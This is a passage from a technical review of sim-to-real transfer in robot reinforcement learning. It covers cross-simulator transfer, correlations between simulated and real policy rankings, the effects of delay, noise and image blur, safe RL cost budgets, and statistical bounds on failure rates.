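Policies trained in Bullet failed in MuJoCo, while policies trained in MuJoCo often kept more than half their return in Bullet. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that MuJoCo is the best engine to transfer from. But Bullet's pendulum may be easier to balance, since DDPG's policies earned only 17 points in MuJoCo, where they had trained, and 105 in Bullet. They also find that success depended on the task and not on the algorithm, except that on the double pendulum PPO kept two-thirds of its return and DDPG less than a quarter. HalfCheetah appears among the successes, but its policies had negative returns even in the engine where they trained, so they had little skill to transfer.

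The cart-pole results are the most surprising because the system is simple. PPO policies earned 193 to 195 points out of 200 in the version they were trained on. Policies moved from OpenAI Gym's hand-written equations to ODE earned 76, and those moved the other way earned 118. Policies moved between Bullet and either of the other two earned 13 to 26. A cart-pole has no foot hitting a floor, so different contact models probably don't explain the drops.

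Versions of a task built for different simulators can differ in more than the physics engine. In Bullet's Ant, for example, most of the observed variables are dummies, so a policy trained there never learns to use the readings it gets in MuJoCo. The experiment therefore can't show how much of each loss comes from the engine's physics. It does show that success in one simulator is weak evidence of success in another that is supposed to model the same system.

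### A second simulation in place of reality

Hardware tests are rare because they are slow and can damage the robot. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) estimates that learning a stable gait takes tens of millions of interactions, which would mean months of continuous operation on a physical robot. Someone would also have to supervise the robot and reset it after falls. Testing takes less time than training, but a full grid is still impractical. The 1,000-cell test described earlier, with 30 episodes per cell, would take about 67 hours of hopping for one Hopper policy that never fell, and someone would have to rebuild the robot 999 times.

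Many papers therefore use a second parameter setting in place of reality. In *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026) propose combining scarce real data with plentiful data from an inaccurate simulator, using the simulated data to reduce random error in the critic's estimates and correcting for the simulator's bias. In their experiments, the "real" world is also a simulation, usually MuJoCo with its default settings. The "simulator" is MuJoCo with changes to properties such as gravity, friction, joint damping, body lengths or actuator strength.

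This arrangement lets them choose the size of the gap, whereas a single real robot would have given them only one gap to study. On Ant, their method performed about as well as its competitors at small and medium gaps and clearly better at the large one. They can also measure the critic's error directly by running ten episodes from each state and action in a test set and averaging the returns. They couldn't do this with a real humanoid, because nobody can return it to the same mid-stride position, with the same joint velocities, ten times.

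But using a second simulation as the "real" world also removes many of the difficulties of hardware. Both worlds share an engine and its contact model, and the policy receives exact joint positions and velocities in each. The method also has to reset the simulator to states that the robot visited in the "real" world, which only requires copying numbers when both worlds run in MuJoCo. On a physical robot, someone would first have to estimate those states from sensor readings, and Hemo and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly apply when the full state is unavailable.

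*ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of substitution into a standard benchmark. It is also motivated by the gap between simulation and reality, but it reverses the roles. Default MuJoCo is the source environment, and the target is a copy with, for example, friction or gravity at 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times the default. The default Ant therefore represents the simulator in *ODRL* and reality in the other paper. Both designs are reasonable ways to compare algorithms under a known shift, but neither tests whether the shift resembles the one a robot would face.

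### Do simulated rankings predict real ones?

To test whether simulation predicts real performance, researchers run the same policies in simulation and in the real world, then correlate the scores. Pearson's r measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman's ρ does the same for ranks, and Kendall's τ is the share of policy pairs ranked in the same order in both settings minus the share ranked in opposite orders. All three can be perfect even when the scores differ, for example if a simulator exactly halves every real success rate.

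The study closest to the MuJoCo walking tasks gives mixed results. In *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, Khor and Weng (2025) ask which saved policy an engineer should put on a robot once the training reward has levelled off. They trained policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot in the Isaac Gym simulator, then ranked them by average reward in MuJoCo and on the real robot.

Thirteen of the policies had to step in place without disturbance. Their training rewards had a negative Spearman correlation with their real rewards. Their MuJoCo rewards had a positive correlation with the real ones, but it was below 0.25, and adding a trained adversary that pushed the simulated robot made the prediction slightly worse. The policies all came from the stage of training where reward had stopped rising, so they may have performed similarly enough for small errors to change their ranking.

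Khor and Weng propose a more pessimistic predictor. It gives more weight to the low-reward states that a policy visited in simulation, with a limit k on how far the weights may shift. Ranking the policies by this reweighted average raised the correlation to 0.55 at the best value of k. Even if k had been fixed in advance, a correlation across 13 policies would need to reach about 0.56 to be significant at the 5% level. Their proof that the predictor ranks policies at least as well as plain simulation assumes that reweighting reduces the variance of the reward, which is not always true. If a robot earns a reward of 1 in 90% of states and 0 in the rest, shifting weight until the bad states count for 20% raises the variance from 0.09 to 0.16.

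Another five policies walked over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. The simulator contained none of these objects and instead applied forces of up to 20 newtons to the ankles and feet. Simulation and reality ranked the five policies identically on a score based on most of the training reward, but the correlation between them was −0.3 when the score counted only the torso's tilt and rotation. The pessimistic predictor raised that correlation to as high as 0.9. Five policies are too few for a precise estimate, since two random rankings of five have a 1 in 120 chance of matching perfectly.

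Most of the recent comparisons between simulated and real trials use robot arms controlled by vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These policies usually learn from human demonstrations, not from reward. *REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on seven tasks under five visual and behavioural perturbations, in nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated trials. Progress on the tasks in simulation correlated strongly with real progress, overall and under each perturbation.

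They first had to correct the simulated arm, which strayed from the real one's path when it replayed the same commands. They adjusted 14 numbers, the friction and motor inertia at each of seven joints, to minimise the total squared difference between real and simulated joint angles,

Σ ‖q_real − q_sim‖²,

over three recorded movements. Their result therefore supports a simulator calibrated to one particular machine. Nobody can calibrate the standard Hopper in this way, because it isn't a model of any real robot.

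*MANIGUARD* (2026) tests whether simulation also predicts the effect of a perturbation. It compares three policies in four matched settings, with 30 simulated and 30 real trials per policy in each setting. The policies ranked in the same order in simulation and reality in all four settings. Changing the target object or its location also moved simulated and real performance in the same direction, except in one case where the real success rate could not fall any further. Unsafe behaviour occurred in both simulated and real trials, but at different rates, so the simulated rate can't serve as an estimate of real risk.

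Other studies vary in what they correlate. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) and *RoboLab* (2026) compare their simulated success rates with results from RoboArena, a network of real test stations. *X2Real* (2026) follows a single policy across several tasks, so it tests whether simulation identifies the harder tasks, not the better policies. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compares five trained policies. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) compares its own simulator with an IsaacLab baseline on tasks that include a flexible rope.

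| Study | Comparison | Correlation with real results |
|---|---|---|
| *MolmoSpaces* | picking up objects, 752 real trials | Pearson 0.96, Spearman 0.98 |
| *MANIGUARD* | three policies in four settings | Pearson 0.91 for success, 0.88 for safe success |
| *X2Real* | one policy across tasks | Pearson 0.74 for success, 0.84 for partial progress |
| *RoboLab* | four policies | Spearman 1.00, Pearson 0.68 |
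| *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* | five policies | Kendall 0.60 |
| *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation*, IsaacLab baseline | pushing a T-shaped block | Pearson 0.65 |
| *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation*, IsaacLab baseline | routing a rope | Pearson 0.24 |

The weakest correlation is for the rope, which bends as the robot handles it. Several of the others were calculated from very few policies. *RoboLab*'s perfect ranking of four policies would happen by chance once in 24 tries. A Kendall correlation of 0.60 among five policies means that simulation put eight of the ten pairs in the right order.

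How much the other two pairs matter depends on how far those policies differ in real performance. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) measures this with the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this metric takes the largest gap in real performance among the pairs that simulation puts in the wrong order, then averages these gaps over the policies. The average was only 0.064, or about six percentage points of success, for the five policies in the table. For the rope task in IsaacLab it was 0.27, so choosing a policy by its simulated score there could mean picking one that performs much worse in reality than another.

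These results support using a calibrated simulator to choose between clearly different policies for rigid objects. They are less useful for judging the sweeps described earlier, because none of the studies in the table changes a robot's own mass or friction by known amounts, both in simulation and on hardware, and compares the two curves. Even that comparison might not hold for another robot of the same design, because the Physical Atari policies performed worse on a second machine built to the same design.

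### Delay, noise and combined changes

A simulator can at least include more hardware problems than changes in mass and friction. In later RobustRLlib experiments, Chen and colleagues tested the library's strongest online algorithm, ATLA-SA, and its strongest offline algorithm, RORL, under several kinds of change, first separately and then together. They used Hopper and Pusher, a task in which a simulated arm pushes an object to a goal. The ranges for the changes come from two earlier projects that trained policies for real robots.

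| Kind of change | Hopper | Pusher |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | friction × 0.38–1.06, link mass × 0.81–1.17, motor strength × 0.84–1.14, pushes of 119 N | link mass × 0.03–32, object mass × 0.11–3.8, joint damping × 0.02–1,800, motor strength × 0.18–5.7 |
| Timing | actions 1 or 2 steps late | varying time between decisions |
| Noise | on torques | on sensor readings |
| Goal | unchanged | moved by 25 cm |

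Changed dynamics hurt performance most on both tasks. This supports the attention researchers give to physical parameters, but it doesn't show that dynamics matter more than delay or noise in general, because the dynamics row combines four changes in each task and some of Pusher's ranges are very wide.

Delay was the second most harmful change on Hopper, where it reduced the score by about two-thirds. The actions were at most 16 milliseconds late, and both pendulum controllers could tolerate much longer delays. Chen and colleagues explain that a late action makes a balancing robot fall but would only slow down some other tasks. On Pusher, the second most harmful change was moving the goal, which lowered the score by a quarter.

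Applying all the changes together lowered scores more than any single change did, and both algorithms fell below half of their nominal scores. That is unsurprising on Hopper, where delay alone cut scores to about a third of nominal. The experiment doesn't show whether the effects of the changes make each other worse or just add up.

The best algorithm also depends on the kind of change. In the single-change tests on Hopper, DR-SAC led the online methods under changed dynamics and did best when actions arrived late, but ATLA-SA did best with noisy observations or altered actions. Someone who tested only changed physics would choose DR-SAC, the wrong choice for a robot whose main problem is a poor sensor.

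For policies that use cameras, changes in the image can matter more than changes in the physics. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the VLA policy π0.5 to use two arms to insert a battery into a computer mouse, then changed eight properties of the simulation one at a time. The policy kept 0.95 of its nominal performance at the largest change in gravity, but only 0.33 at the strongest image blur. The amount of change in the image doesn't explain the loss, because blur altered the image by only 13%, while a change in brightness altered it about seven times as much and did almost no harm. *RoboLab* similarly found that policies were highly sensitive to small shifts of the robot's wrist camera.

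Gravity and blur have no common scale, so a stronger change in gravity might have done as much damage as the blur. The score measures how closely the arms' joints follow a recorded demonstration, so a score of 0.95 doesn't mean that the battery went in 95% as often. The experiment also covers only one policy and one task. But it shows that a policy can pass a gravity test and still fail when its camera is slightly out of focus. The standard MuJoCo tasks can't reveal this weakness, because they give the policy joint positions and velocities instead of images.

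### What the return leaves out

A high return can also come from behaviour that nobody would accept on a real machine. The quadruped's SAC policy, whose jerky commands could have damaged the motors, was fast in simulation. Safe reinforcement learning deals with this by recording a cost as well as a reward, and looking for a policy that maximises the return while keeping

average total cost per episode ≤ d,

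where d is a budget.

Chen and colleagues used such a cost in a simulated task where a robot arm must pull a drawer open by at least 30 cm. The cost rises when the arm violates its joint limits, and the budget is 20 per episode. They compared PPO with four variants under fourteen changes beyond the training ranges, including a heavier cabinet, a more slippery handle and slower responses to commands. DR-PPO adds domain randomisation to PPO. SPiDR-PPO also randomises the physics, but adds a cost penalty that grows with uncertainty about an action's outcome. Both opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes, but SPiDR-PPO stayed within the joint-limit budget in 84% of episodes and DR-PPO in none.

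The two policies have the same success rate. Their difference in cost is not surprising, because DR-PPO learned to maximise its reward under a wide range of physics, and its training never penalised it for exceeding the joint limits. The 0% also doesn't show how far its episodes exceeded the budget, since an episode with a cost of 21 fails just as one with a cost of 2,000 does. The 84% may not be good enough for a real arm either, as nearly one episode in six still went over budget.

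In the same set of experiments, Chen and colleagues tested walking on a simulated G1. They measured return under five conditions outside the training ranges, such as links 50% heavier than normal, and separately measured how often the robot stayed upright for 20 seconds when its actions were delayed by 20 to 80 milliseconds. The two policies with the highest returns kept the robot upright in only about a quarter of the delayed episodes. Each result comes from three training seeds, but the gap between return and safety is large in both tasks.

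### Between and beyond the tested values

Even with the right score and the right parameters, a sweep tests only a finite number of settings. What happens in between depends on L, the limit that Xu and colleagues assume on how fast the return changes with a parameter. If two tested values are a distance h apart and the policy's return is R at both, its return anywhere between them is at least

R − L·h/2.

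A finer grid makes h smaller and the bound tighter, but at a distance d beyond the last tested value, the bound is R − L·d, which keeps falling as d grows. L is also unknown. The tested points give a lower limit on L, but they can't rule out a sudden drop somewhere else. For instance, the low-gain pendulum controller's perfect scores up to 1.25 kg don't predict the drop at 2 kg.

Drawing settings at random instead of from a grid lets a tester put an upper bound on a policy's failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that the policy survives n independent random tests is (1 − p)^n. After 300 tests with no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below 1%. After 20 tests with no failures, the tester can say only that p is below 14%, at the same confidence. Both bounds apply only to the distribution the tester drew from. If the tester drew masses between 0.8 and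 1.2 times the default, 300 successes put no limit on the failure rate at 1.5 times the default, or on a robot with a delay that the simulator left out.

The condition k_p > m·g·l applies to every mass, including untested ones, because it follows from the pendulum's equation of motion. But it depends on that equation being right, and it was no longer sufficient once the controller reacted with a delay.

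Measurements on the real robot can show which range a sweep needs to cover. For the battery task, Chen and colleagues used logs from the real arms to measure an execution delay of 83 milliseconds and command noise of 0.020 radians. Both values fell at the second of their four test levels, so the simulated test included the measured conditions and went beyond them.
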